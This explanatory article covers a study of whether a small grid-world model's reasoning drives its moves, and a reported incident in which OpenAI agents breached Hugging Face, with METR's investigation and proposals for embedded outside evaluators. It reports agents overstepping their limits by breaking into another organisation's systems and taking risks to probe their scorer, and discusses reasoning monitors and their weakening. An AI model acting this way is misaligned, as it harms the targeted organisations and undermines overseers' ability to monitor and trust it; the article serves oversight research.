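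In one experiment, the model mostly followed the reasoning it was given, even though that reasoning came from a different situation. The researchers combined the grid from one decision with part of the reasoning from another decision that had led to a different move, then made the model choose immediately. Across 396 such pairs, the model gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that matched the reasoning, depending on how much of it they included, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made in that grid.

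In another experiment, the researchers stopped the model partway through its reasoning and added a sentence saying that its second-choice move was correct. The table covers the 201 cases in which the model had made a different move in the original run. The left column gives the probability the model assigned to that original move just before they added the sentence.

| Probability of the original move | Cases in which the model switched to the suggested move |
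|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | 100% |
| 0.7 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence changed the model's preferred move in only 9.6 per cent of cases, so the text did affect the choice. But a flat assertion that a move is correct is stronger than most of what a model writes while thinking, and the model had no chance to reconsider before it chose.

Okcu and colleagues also edited the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes as it processes text, at a place where this activity was a good indicator of how settled the decision was. Pushing the activity towards a particular move produced that move in 3.6 per cent of cases, no more often than a random push of the same size. Replacing all the activity at that place, which covered up to 12 tokens, with activity from another decision produced the other decision's move in at most 20.8 per cent of pairs.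 Other edits might have worked better, but being able to read something from a model's internal activity doesn't guarantee that changing the activity there will control the model.

The reasoning was a less reliable guide to when the model decided. The researchers stopped the model at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. In the 753 decisions where the model explicitly stated its choice, its preference had nearly always settled before the statement, by a median of 523 tokens. Some of the later reasoning may therefore have justified a choice the model would have made anyway.

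The study takes its name from a measure of how well the model's moves fitted its apparent beliefs and preferences. The researchers estimated the model's beliefs about its position from its internal activity, and the value it placed on each position from its past moves. The belief-action gap is then:

R = (expected value of the best move) − (expected value of the move the model made)

A gap of zero means the model made the move its estimated beliefs and values favoured. Over 3,194 decisions, the gap averaged 0.467 when the model had to move without reasoning and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The exact sizes are uncertain because the estimated values weren't very good at predicting moves. On positions kept out of the fitting, they predicted 29.2 per cent of moves without reasoning and 45.2 per cent with it. Random guessing among four moves would get 25 per cent.

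The study also gives three examples in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but moved into the wall anyway, much as Claude Haiku broke its own stated rule at poker. These cases are a reason not to assume that a correct statement in an agent's reasoning caused its next action.

These results come from one small model in a simple grid, so the percentages are weak evidence about OpenAI's research model. The study does support METR's approach of treating the reasoning as a clue and comparing it with messages and actions. The agents took risks to study the scorer, which is fairly strong evidence that they wanted to understand it. The claim that few wanted to deceive people has weaker support, because it depends mostly on what they didn't write.

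Reasoning can also serve as a warning. In hindsight, OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its newer flagship model, had become less informative to monitors.

### Outside evaluators inside the laboratories

METR had called for independent investigations of such incidents before it published its findings. As The Decoder reports, it wanted investigators to examine the agents' reasoning, any attempts to deceive people, the training behind the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. It acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months. METR had six days at OpenAI and didn't cover the training or the remedies.

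In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more lasting arrangement in which laboratories would embed outside evaluators. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match the commitment.

METR's experience suggests that evaluators would benefit from spending time inside a laboratory. Its researchers first thought that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On their third visit, they learned that it was the name of one of the most influential agents. The fuller set of transcripts also let them trace almost any message to its author. Evaluators already at the laboratory when an incident began could ask for records sooner, and might be able to question a model before the company shut it down.

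They would still depend on the company. OpenAI recorded the transcripts, ran the searches that selected them and controlled what METR could publish. METR's sample of 100 messages was a good test for missing transcripts, but OpenAI supplied those messages too. Hardware attestation might show which software recorded a transcript, but not whether the company handed over every transcript it had.

Evaluators would be more independent if they could retrieve records themselves, choose their own questions and publish without the company's approval. They could also compare the company's records with the victim's. In July, Hugging Face had evidence of the break-in that OpenAI didn't control, but an incident that stayed inside one laboratory would leave no such evidence.
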